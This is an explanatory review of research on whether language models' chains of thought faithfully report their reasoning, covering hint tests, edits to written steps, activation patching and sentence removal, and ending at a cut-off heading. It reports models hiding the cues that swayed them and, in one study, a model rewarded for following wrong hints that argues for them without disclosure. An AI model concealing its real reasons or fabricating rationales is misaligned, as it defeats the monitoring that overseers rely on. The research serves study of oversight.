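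Long chains can also look more human than they are. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote more about sentences that people find hard to process, such as those that lead a reader to expect the wrong grammatical structure. But it also commonly wrote around 1,000 tokens, and sometimes about 3,000, about the simple sentences included for comparison.

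## Do models mention the things that swayed their answers?

Norman Maier knew that some of his participants were wrong about how they had solved the two-cord problem, because he had given them the hint himself by setting a cord swinging. Researchers who run hint tests on language models have the same advantage, because they plant the cue. Most published claims that chains of thought are unfaithful rest on such tests.

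Suppose the test question is which planet has the shortest day, and the options are (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Mars and (D) Saturn.

1. The researchers ask the question as it stands. The model answers B, which is right.
2. They ask it again in a fresh conversation and add a cue to another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D."
3. They keep the case only if the model now answers D. If it stays with B or moves to A or C, there is no sign that it followed the cue.
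4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the chain of thought and decides whether it credits the professor.

Suppose the model writes in its second chain that Saturn turns once in under eleven hours, much faster than Earth or Mars, and concludes that the answer is D. The facts about Saturn are true, but the model answered B without the professor's opinion and D with it, and nothing else in the input changed. The chain doesn't mention the professor, so it counts as unfaithful. The model's score is the share of such switches in which it credits the cue in its chain.

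Maier couldn't give the same person his problem twice without their remembering the first attempt, but a model starts fresh each time, so researchers can compare its two answers.

Miles Turpin and three colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they put solved examples before each question and arranged the options so that the right answer to every example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on the real question and gave other reasons for it. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), a preprint by Barez and colleagues, reports that this changed up to 36% of answers. But in Turpin's paper, 36% is the largest fall in accuracy, which doesn't count switches from one wrong answer to another.

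### Chen and colleagues' six hints

The best-known hint test is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They used six kinds of hint with questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA, a harder set on graduate-level science. Some hints pointed to the right answer and others to a wrong one.

| Type | What the model sees |
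|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user or a Stanford professor suggests an option |
| Consistency | An earlier turn makes it look as if the model has already chosen that option |
| Visual pattern | A black square marks the right option in each solved example, and the hinted option in the real question |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question include an answer |
| Grader hacking | A piece of grading code shows which answer it accepts |
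| Unethical information | A message announces unauthorised access to the system and gives the answer |

A model's answers can vary from run to run, so some switches to the hinted option would have happened without the hint. Chen and colleagues correct for this. Let *p* be the proportion of cases in which the model moves from another option to the hinted one, *q* the proportion in which it moves to some other option, and *n* the number of options. Excluding the original answer and the hinted one leaves *n* − 2 options. If random moves fall evenly, about *q*/(*n* − 2) of the cases will reach the hinted option by chance. The proportion of switches that the hint caused is then

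α = 1 − *q* / ((*n* − 2) × *p*)

and the normalised score is the raw score divided by α, with a ceiling of 100%.

For example, take 100 four-option questions on which the model did not originally choose the hinted option. With the hint, it switches to that option on 30 questions and to one of the other two on 8. Those 8 switches average 4 per option, so chance explains about 4 of the 30, and α is 26/30, or 0.87. If the chain of thought cites the hint as a reason in 9 of the 30 cases, the raw score is 30%, and dividing by α gives a normalised score of 35%.

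According to Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For the class of prompts that includes the unauthorised-access message, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The unfaithful chains of thought were on average substantially longer than the faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving the hint out to save space. The models also tended to mention the hints less often on harder questions.

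Chen and colleagues then tested whether rewarding correct answers would help. They thought that a model trained on problems hard enough to need a chain of thought would rely on its chain more, and so mention more of what it was using. They trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult maths and coding problems, rewarding only the results and not what the chain mentioned. The score at first rose by 63% of its starting value on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, then levelled off at 28% and 20% despite much more training.

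In another experiment, Anthropic researchers rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. It learned to choose them on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the test environments it mentioned the hint in its chain of thought less than 2% of the time. Instead, it often argued for the wrong answer. In Anthropic's example, the question is which of four things increases cancer risk, the hint points to fish, and the model argues at length for fish.

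Anthropic acknowledges that the hints were contrived, the questions were all multiple-choice, and the models came from only two companies. The questions were also easy enough for the models to answer without a chain of thought. On a task that needs one, it may be harder for a model to leave out what it relies on.

These scores are low, but they are an improvement over older models. In *Inference Time Compute More Faithful*, James Chua and Owain Evans compared reasoning models with ordinary ones asked to think step by step. Among the ordinary models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often scored 0%, and others such as GPT-4o did similarly poorly. The Qwen and Gemini reasoning models did much better, although their scores varied a lot between cues.

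### Twelve open-weight models

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers. He gave them 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA with his own versions of Chen's six hints, which always pointed to a wrong answer. The visual-pattern hint rarely changed an answer, so he left it out of the main analysis. The other five hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, roughly a third of those that used them.

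With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the chains acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the switches. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Chen's figure. Young did not correct his score for chance, but a correction would only raise it. To explain the difference from Chen's figure, he suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the version of R1 may have changed, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment.

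Size did not predict faithfulness: two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, scored 56.3% and 81.0%. The kind of hint mattered more. When a hint changed their answer, the models acknowledged it 35.5% of the time if it was a supposed earlier answer of their own, 53.9% if it was a professor's opinion, 77.7% if it was a leaked grading key, and 79.4% if it was unauthorised information. Young guesses that training encourages models to flag ethical violations and that deferring to an expert conflicts with training to reason independently, but his experiment can't test this.

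Young also compared the reasoning text with the final answer, which is what a user normally reads. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as models suppressing what they had internally recognised. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and models aren't usually asked to list their influences there. Keyword counts also overstate how often the reasoning text acknowledges the hint's influence. *Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* observes that open-source reasoning models almost always begin by summarising the question, and often repeat the hint as they do so. Still, someone who reads only the final answer will usually see no mention of the hint, even when the reasoning text contains one.

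### One set of chains, three scores

A judge may check whether a chain of thought mentions the hint, or whether it shows that the answer depended on the hint. For example, a chain might begin "The professor suggests D, but let me work it out," and then answer D. It mentions the professor's suggestion but presents the answer as the result of independent work.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 switches in three ways. A list of 38 text patterns, which could detect only mentions of the hint, counted 74.4% as faithful. A two-stage method accepted any chain that matched a pattern and sent the rest to three language models, which voted on whether the answer depended on the hint. It counted 82.6% as faithful. Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case for dependence on the hint and counted 69.7% as faithful.

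| Hint | Switches | Two-stage method | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The two-stage method and Sonnet disagreed on 885 of the chains involving the professor. In all but 2, the two-stage method counted the chain as faithful and Sonnet didn't. This suggests that the models usually mentioned the professor but often didn't present his opinion as their reason.

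The choice of judge also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the two-stage method, with 98.9%, and seventh according to Sonnet, with 68.3%. These results contradict the claim in *Lie to Me* that the rankings are stable across the two methods. Young did not label any cases by hand, so his data can't show which judge is right. He recommends that researchers report a range of scores from several judges.

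Even a perfect score can be misleading. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes a wrapper that checks whether the model's explanation credits the hint. If it doesn't, the wrapper deletes the hint and uses the answer the model gives without it. The model returns to its original answer, so the case no longer counts as a switch. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input and the checker makes no mistakes, the explanation credits the hint in every remaining switch, and the score is 100%. The wrapper protects the user from an undisclosed hint, but it doesn't make the model's own chains of thought more faithful.

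### Asking the model to report hints

Models that leave hints out by default might mention them if asked. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested this with 11 models and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. When simply told to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. Telling them that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made no reliable difference (21.8%).

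These percentages include trials in which the model ignored the hint and so had no particular reason to mention it. They are therefore not comparable with Chen's or Young's.

Instructing the models to check for hints and state any they found raised the acknowledgment rate to 100%. The models were also recorded as reporting hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none, their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points, and they became 23.7 points more likely to follow the hints. Mehta detected acknowledgments by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", so some of the false reports may be statements that there was no hint. The drop in accuracy doesn't depend on that method. Drawing attention to a cue can make it more influential, much as asking people for reasons can change how they solve a problem.

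Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, and they said yes 99.4% of the time. He concludes that the models had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But the question was still in the conversation, so a model could find the hint there when asked, whether or not it had affected the answer.

### Thirty models in 2026

Anthropic had written in its safety reports on several newer Claude models that hint tests no longer worked well because the models had largely stopped following the hints. In August 2026, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, checked this by repeating Chen's test on ten Claude models and twenty others, including GPT and Gemini models. All thirty still followed hints, though wrong hints less often than correct ones. The newer Claude models followed hints less than the older ones in Chen's study. Leaked grading code swayed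 Claude Sonnet 4.5 most easily, while a user's opinion hardly swayed it at all.

Every model also acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, by a median of about 34 percentage points. Cornish and Rogers (2025) had found a larger gap on 445 logic puzzles in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. R1 acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases and helpful hints in fewer than 2%. But it rechecked its answers less when it had a helpful hint, which suggests the hint affected its reasoning.

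Part of the gap on the thirty models comes from the experiment's design. A correct hint can produce a switch only on a question that the model first got wrong, and a model sometimes gets such a question right on a second try without any hint. Sonnet 4.5 did so about 15% of the time. Chen's correction assumes that random changes of answer are spread evenly across the options, so it underestimates how many are to the correct one. The researcher therefore asked each of these questions several more times without a hint and dropped any that the model got right at least once, about 41% of them. The median gap fell to 19 points but remained in all thirty models. A gap of 21 points also remained when any mention of the hint was counted, whether or not the answer depended on it.

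It may be easier for a model to leave out a hint that is correct, because a model can usually build a sound argument for the right answer once it has that answer. The omission is also harder for a reader to detect, since the answer is right and the argument is good, even though the model might not have produced either without the hint.

The DeepSeek-R1 results did not replicate. R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and its chains of thought credited the hints far more often. The researcher could not explain the first difference. The second may come from the choice of judge model, because Claude 3 Opus gave a score close to Chen's, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 gave a much higher one on the same transcripts. Even a single chain can be hard to classify. In one case, R1 reasoned its way to option B on a contract law question, then added that the metadata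 confirmed it. Claude 3 Opus counted this as relying on the hint, but Opus 4.8 didn't.

Another reason for caution is that language models carried out the experiments, using an automated research scaffold. A person designed almost all of the experiments and checked the results, but the scaffold made mistakes, including a first judge prompt that favoured "unfaithful" in doubtful cases. The researcher was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions. The newer closed models also return only summaries of their reasoning. The GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them, but the summariser may have dropped some mentions.

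### Is leaving out the hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Every chain leaves out some real influences, and the one about Saturn may be accurate in what it includes. Perhaps the professor's remark drew the model's attention to Saturn, and the facts about Saturn's rotation then led it to D.

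Models may also have little reason to write the hint down. *Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* points out that models often answer questions like these in under 500 tokens, so they are unlikely to lose track of a hint in the prompt. If the chain of thought serves as working notes, it only needs to contain what the model must write down to continue.

Zaman and Srivastava tested two small Llama models and Gemma 3 4B on three sets of reasoning questions. As in earlier studies, when a hint made a model switch its answer, the chain of thought usually didn't mention the hint (at least 80% of the time). But many of these chains passed other tests of faithfulness, which check whether the answer changes when the written steps are deleted or the model is made to unlearn them.

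They then checked whether a model that leaves out the hint on one attempt would mention it on another. They generated 128 responses to each hinted question and kept those that switched to the hinted answer. Their measure, *faithful@k*, is the probability that at least one of *k* responses drawn from these mentions the hint. If *n* responses switched and *c* of them mention it, this is

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

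where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* items from *n*. With a professor's opinion as the hint, Gemma's score was close to 90% at *k* = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. With metadata or black squares, extra attempts made little difference to any of the three. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

The measure can't support that conclusion. If 40 responses to a question switch to the hinted answer and only 4 of them mention the hint, faithful@1 is 10% but faithful@16 is 88%. A score near 90% is therefore compatible with a model that omits the hint nine times in ten, and a user normally sees only one chain. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions would produce similar growth for every kind of hint. But random mentions of the metadata would still give a nearly flat curve over sixteen attempts if they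 were very rare. They also attribute much of the effect to tight token limits, but the experiment increased the number of chains, not their length.

Their judge was also inaccurate. By their own reading, only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the chains that mentioned the hint. They repeated the other tests on only the chains that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same findings, but the recheck they describe does not cover faithful@k.

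A different experiment supports them better. They took chains that a model had written after seeing a hint but that didn't mention the hint, and placed them after the same questions without it. The hinted answer became more probable. In the planet example, the model would read the argument for Saturn without the professor's hint and still be more likely to answer D. With the professor hint, this held for all three small models on all three sets of questions. With metadata, the hint's direct effect was usually larger than its effect through the chain, and in one larger model, Qwen3-32B, the chain made the hinted answer less probable.

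So a chain that omits a hint can still help produce the answer, and a low hint score is no evidence that the written steps have no effect on it. But by the definition Barez and colleagues use, a faithful account must disclose every critical factor, including a hint that flips the answer. A reader of the Saturn argument won't learn why the model chose D over B. In these tests, then, leaving out the hint is unfaithful, though less so than inventing a rationale, as in the case for fish.

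How often a model mentions hints may also be related to how much it relies on its written steps. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma 3 4B with an extra reward for chains whose order mattered to the answer. The reward did not depend on hints, but the trained model acknowledged hints that influenced its answer 34.0% of the time, compared with 20.2% for the best alternative tested. The result comes from one small model, and another language model judged the responses.

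### Questions without a planted hint

A score of 25% covers only questions on which a hint changed the answer, and the hint is usually something that never appears in real use, so the score does not imply that three-quarters of a model's ordinary chains are unfaithful. A high score doesn't show that ordinary chains are complete either. A model might reliably mention planted hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked grading key, but leave out a memorised answer, a preference for the first option or a bias from its training. Researchers didn't plant those influences, so they don't know what to look for.

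Zaman and Srivastava raise a related worry about training models to mention planted cues. Tests of whether this training carries over to other cues have used ones very similar to those in training, so a higher score may show only that the models have learned to report that kind of cue.

Researchers can look for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether one thing was bigger than another and, separately, whether the second was bigger than the first. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave plausible reasons each time, so at least one of the arguments had to be wrong. The contradiction doesn't show what caused the error.

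Arcuschin and colleagues also collected solutions in which a model reached its answer through a clearly illogical step, and tested whether the models could recognise such steps. In a separate conversation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking flagged all 13 of its solutions that people had confirmed as illogical. But it also flagged 40 of its other 56 solutions, so its flags did little to distinguish the illogical solutions from the others. The researchers took the 13 correct flags as evidence that the strongest models know when they are making logical errors, but a model that recognises an error on a second reading may not have been aware of it while writing.

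## Does the answer depend on the steps that were written?

Researchers can catch a chain of thought leaving out a planted hint, but they learn little from this about the steps it does contain. To find out whether those steps helped produce the answer, they change the text and see whether the answer changes. These experiments test causal relevance and causal dependence, two of the four requirements for a faithful report.

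### Four ways to edit a chain

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four edits to the chain of thought that later experiments build on. They used an assistant model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, most three to six sentences long. They then prompted it for the single most likely answer.

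One question was about an imaginary people, the Huhulians. Thirty per cent of them own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model wrote that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and chose that option.

| Edit | What it does to the Huhulian chain | Result that would count against the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The chain stops partway, and the model must answer | The answer stays the same |
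| Mistake | 24% becomes 20%, and the model writes the rest of the chain from there | The answer stays the same |
| Paraphrase | A language model rewords the beginning, and the original model continues | Accuracy falls, so the exact wording was carrying hidden information |
| Filler | Dots replace the whole chain | Accuracy improves over a direct answer, so extra tokens help without any reasoning in them |

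After the mistake, the Huhulian chain arrived at 6%, which was not an option, and the model settled on 4.67%.

To score truncation, Lanham and colleagues cut each chain after every sentence and recorded how often the model gave the same answer as it did with the full chain. The more often it does so early on, the less the rest of the chain can have mattered. If we plot this match rate against the share of the chain that the model saw, the score is the area above the line, or *area over the curve*. These figures are invented:

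| Share of the chain shown | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area over the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions | 40% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Easy science questions | 95% | 97% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 0.02 |

For the algebra questions, the match rate averages 45%, 60%, 80% and 95% over the four quarters of the chain. The mean is 70%, so the area under the curve is 0.70 of the chart and the area above it is 0.30.

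A score of 0.30 suggests that the chain contributed to the answer, because the model would often have answered differently without it and the answer kept changing as more of the chain appeared. A score of 0.02 suggests that the model could have answered without the chain, since it gives the same answer 95% of the time without any of the steps. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning *post-hoc* when the model produces it after the conclusion is settled. They acknowledge that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful and that other reasoning can be unfaithful.

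The real scores varied widely between tasks:

| Questions | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy without and with the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% and 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% and 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% and 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% and 96% |

The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy. On LogiQA, unusually, the chain often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy. The model was evidently using its chains there, but they changed right answers to wrong ones about as often as wrong answers to right ones.

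Neither of the other edits exposed a problem. Dots in place of the written steps didn't raise accuracy on any task, though they did in Pfau and colleagues' experiments. Paraphrasing the steps made almost no difference, which is evidence against the model hiding information in its choice of words.

Lanham and colleagues also found that on seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after a chain of thought more often than the 175-billion model did. They concluded that larger models tend to reason less faithfully. But a model that can work out the answer without writing steps will give the same answer with or without a chain. This measure would therefore fall as models improved, even if their chains stayed equally accurate. The paper's results on addition problems fit this explanation, since models relied on the chain less when the sums were easier.

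Truncation adds no foreign text, whereas an inserted mistake can make the rest of the chain read oddly, and the model may react to the oddness. *LIFT* (2025) uses a finer version of the truncation test, measuring how much the log-probability of the answer falls when a step and everything after it are removed. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 with the full chain and 0.3 without those steps, the score is ln 0.9 − ln 0.3, or about 1.1. This measure detects an effect even when the model's top answer stays the same.

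### The line that states the answer

Chains usually end by stating the answer, so Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the beginnings of theirs. Garcia (2026) argues in *The Last Word Often Wins* that this last line has distorted many experiments that insert mistakes into chains. He gave open-weight models the ready-made solutions from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and corrupted a third of each solution at a time by swapping operations and adding one to numbers. Corrupting the final third could change "The answer is 24" to "The answer is 25".

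Corrupting the final third lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model, by 76 percentage points. When Garcia deleted only the answer line from 300 solutions and repeated the test, accuracy fell by 4 points, from 96% to 92%. The model had mostly been copying the last line in the original test, so the 76-point drop does not show that the important reasoning happens at the end.

He also kept all the reasoning correct but changed the final answer to a wrong one. Models with about 7 billion parameters then got almost none of the problems right. Larger models followed the wrong line less often, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) 30% of the time and Qwen 2.5-32B about 1%. The pattern reversed on 60 made-up problems whose solutions set out the key quantities first and didn't restate the answer. There, corrupting the first third lowered accuracy by 77 points.

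This experiment shows that researchers need to know where a chain states its answer before they interpret a drop in accuracy. It doesn't show how models use their own reasoning while writing it, because the models were reading solutions they hadn't written. Garcia recommends corrupting every part of the chain in turn and testing the model with the question alone, since a model that doesn't need the chain will stay accurate whichever part is corrupted.

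### Harder tasks, more dependence

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) avoided the answer line by cutting the chain right after the altered step and having the model write the rest. They started from 7,691 problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved correctly in at least three steps. A quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, they either changed a number or operation in a step or inserted something such as a confident claim for a wrong option. A language model then sorted the resulting 21,238 continuations into three kinds.

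| Task | Accuracy before any edit | Silent bypass (right answer, no comment on the error) | Self-correction (the text points out the error) | Error propagation (wrong answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model followed the planted error more often on tasks it found harder. But GSM8K got numerical errors while MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard got verbal ones, so the kind of error could have caused the difference. Jia and Mu therefore tested the missing combinations. Verbal errors on GSM8K led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time, while numerical errors on the arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard did so 64.5% of the time. Within MMLU, where every subject had the same format and the same kinds of error, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology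 to 53.7% in global facts.

The split between silent bypass and self-correction is much less reliable. When Jia and Mu reworded the judge's instructions, the share it classed as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two people labelled 500 continuations and agreed with each other on every error that propagated, but they counted many supposed self-corrections as silent bypasses.

An answer can stay the same when a step that helped produce it is damaged, just as the woman could make a slip in her carrying and still get the same sum. Jia and Mu therefore go too far in concluding that on easy tasks the model doesn't use its reasoning, so the chain carries no information for someone monitoring it.

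A model can recover from a planted error because the question and the earlier steps are still in its input. The continuation is also new reasoning, in which the model may recompute the damaged step. If it does this without mentioning it, the continuation is incomplete, like the chain that gives a triangle's side as 16 cm and later uses 13 cm, but this is not evidence that the original chain was false.

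Jia and Mu worry that errors on hard tasks spread before a monitor can intervene. This hurts accuracy but makes the chain more informative, because a reader can see the mistake that led to the wrong answer.

### Edits with a predicted result

An edit can also change an answer merely by confusing the model. To rule this out, researchers can design the edit so that a model using the altered step will give one particular wrong answer.

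Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, did this with chains of made-up facts. In a similar problem, invented here for illustration, the prompt says that the owner of Blick is Grunkum, the city of Grunkum is Tavo, and the city of Dorvel is Pesk, then asks for the city of Blick's owner. The model should write "Step 1: Grunkum" and "Step 2: Tavo". If someone changes the first step to "Dorvel", a model that uses its written steps will answer "Pesk", while a model that goes back to the facts will still answer "Tavo". Any other answer suggests confusion. Because the names are made up, the model can't have learned the answer in training.

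The real problems needed two to six such steps. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane changed a written step, Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of 873 cases. It rarely went back to the facts, even though they contradicted the altered step.

They then left the text unchanged and replaced the activations at the written step with those from a run in which the model had reached the other name. This technique, *activation patching*, produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of 851 cases, compared with 11.3% when they put the same activations in an unrelated position. In the problems they could compare directly, the text edit's success rate was 11.4 percentage points higher. The gap was largest on two-step problems, at 20.2 points, and was 6.6 points on six-step problems.

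Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates faithfulness, because a model may reread its altered transcript. But rereading the transcript is how a model uses a chain of thought, so this seems a weak objection to the text edit. The patch may also have been a weaker intervention, because it replaced activations only from one layer onward, and later tokens could still get the original name from the layers below. Even patching the relevant fact in the prompt, which they treat as the upper limit for patching, changed the answer in only 83% of cases, fewer than the text edit did.

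After patching, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave the predicted answer in 68.4% of cases on two-step problems but only 29.7% on six-step ones. This seems to contradict Jia and Mu, who found more dependence on harder tasks. Jia and Mu's hard tasks may have forced the model to rely on the text it wrote, whereas the smaller Qwen model may not do six-step lookups reliably, even though it got these particular problems right. Results from two models in the same family aren't enough to settle this.

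### Removing one sentence at a time

Testing a model through activations requires access to its parameters. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, wanted a test that would also work on commercial models. They delete one sentence of a chain, show the model the rest, and check whether the answer changes. *Necessity* is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. *Sufficiency* is the share that lead to the same answer when shown alone. Their score is

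necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

If a chain has six sentences, two of which each change the answer when removed, and one of the six is enough on its own to produce the answer, the score is 2/6 × (1 − 1/6), or about 0.28.

They tested 16 models on up to six tasks. Removing a sentence from the written reasoning changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 74% to 88% of the time on five tasks and 24% of the time on medical questions. GPT-5.4's answer changed 0.1% of the time when it judged whether film reviews were positive and 8.8% of the time on GSM8K. For Claude Opus 4.6-R, the rates on those two tasks were 14.8% and 4.8%.

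Comparing these figures with each model's accuracy without a chain gives three categories. Reasoning is *genuine* if the chain improves accuracy by more than 20 points and more than 20% of its sentences are necessary. It is *scaffolding* if the chain improves accuracy that much but few sentences are necessary, and *decoration* if the chain neither improves accuracy that much nor has many necessary sentences. Kimi-K2.5 is the most striking case of scaffolding. On GSM8K it got 2% right when asked for a direct answer and 96% with a chain, but removing a sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time.

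The remaining sentences may have been enough for Kimi to reach its answer, which is a simpler explanation than Basu and Chakraborty's inference that the content of its individual steps is arbitrary. Their procedure leaves every other sentence in place, including any that states the answer, and Garcia showed that such a sentence can decide the result. The prompt also repeats the question, and for film reviews it includes the whole review even when the instruction is to judge from a single sentence. GPT-5.4's sufficiency score of 98.2% may therefore reflect only its ability to judge a film review from the full text.

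High scores can be misleading too. Basu and Chakraborty first measured Claude Opus's necessity on a news-sorting task at 73%, but the figure fell to 3.5% after they fixed a fault in the program that extracted answers.

Results for DeepSeek's reasoning models depend heavily on the test. Basu and Chakraborty found that removing a sentence changed the answers of two DeepSeek-R1 models more than 90% of the time on GSM8K. But Jia and Mu found that a smaller model trained on R1's output was less likely than Gemma to follow planted errors. The two studies used different models as well as different tests. Jia and Mu let the model continue reasoning, which gave it a chance to notice and correct the error.

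### When there is more than one route

One of the film reviews called a film "very, very slow". GPT-5.4 wrote five sentences about the review, including that "slow" points to a flaw, that the tone is critical and that extreme slowness is bad. Removing any one leaves four others that support the same verdict, so no single sentence is necessary, though the model may have used all five.

A model can also have more than one internal route to an answer. In an example that Barez and colleagues credit to Lanham and colleagues, a model explains that √144 is 12 because 144 = 12 × 12, but still answers 12 when that step is deleted. Barez and colleagues say this shows that the model wasn't relying on the step, but they also point out that it may have had another route to 12, such as a memorised fact, which took over when the step was removed. Researchers call this the *Hydra effect*. The deletion therefore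 can't show whether the model never used the step or used it but could do without it.

Basu and Chakraborty answer this objection by arguing that if a model has *k* independent routes to the answer, removing a step can disrupt at most 1/*k* of them, so necessity is at most 1/*k*. They say GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would then imply at least 1,000 routes to a verdict on a film review, which is absurd.

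The argument has its inequality backwards. If necessity is at most 1/*k*, then *k* is at most 1 divided by necessity, so a necessity of 0.1% implies no more than 1,000 routes. Two routes would be enough to explain it, because if either can produce the answer alone, removing a step from one leaves the other intact and the answer doesn't change.

Their own data fit the redundancy explanation better. They wrote reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, and tested three models whose chains they had classed as decorative. Removing a sentence changed the answer 28% to 35% of the time on these reviews, where no one sentence could settle the verdict, compared with 3% to 18% on reviews with a single signal.

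Zhao, Sun and colleagues designed a measure that can detect some backup routes. They alter the numbers in a step twice, once with the surrounding text intact and once with that text corrupted, and average the two effects on the model's confidence in its answer. If two lines each support the answer, altering one has little effect until the other is corrupted too. The measure doesn't help when the backup is a memorised fact, because corrupting the text doesn't change what the model has memorised.

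*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) changes the model's parameters so that it forgets the content of a step, then asks the question again without any reasoning. If the answer changes and the model keeps its other abilities, the answer depended on that content. The paper treats its faithfulness score as a lower bound, since an unchanged answer may only mean that the model had another way to reach it.

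### Steps that look important

Researchers can also measure a step's importance without altering any text. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stop a chain before and after a step and have the model finish it 50 times from each point. The step's importance is the change in how often the model reaches its original answer. In a competition geometry problem, a model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark made no difference, but the second uncovered a sign error and raised the share of completions that reached the original answer from about 52% to 94%.

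They call a step *consequential* if they are at least 95% confident that it changes that share by more than 10 percentage points. They found few such steps when they tested three sizes of Qwen3 model on 180 maths problems. Answers to problems from AIME, a difficult competition, almost always contained at least one, while answers to the easier GSM8K problems contained one less often. This agrees with Jia and Mu's finding about difficulty, though the method is very different.

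Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the consequential steps by reading the chains. The stronger judges beat a baseline based only on how common such steps were, but fell well short of the best score possible given the randomness in the measurements. A judge trained for the task came close to that limit on chains that ended in wrong answers, but recovered only a small part of what could be found on chains that ended in correct ones. Someone reading a correct solution may therefore have little idea which steps affected the answer.

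Measuring importance this way avoids unnatural edits, but it compares each step with what the model would typically have written instead. A step that nearly every attempt includes therefore scores near zero. In the triangle problem, almost every chain works out that the third side is 13 cm, so writing that step barely changes the chance of getting 30 cm, even though the last line adds the 13.

This also weakens one of Du and colleagues' conclusions. With Qwen3-1.7B's thinking mode on, the share of responses likely to end correctly from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61%, and they say these problems were effectively solved before the response began. But the completions they counted include all the reasoning the model went on to write. A high chance of success at the start shows that the model can reliably solve the problem by reasoning, not that it already has the answer.

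### Used but wrongly described

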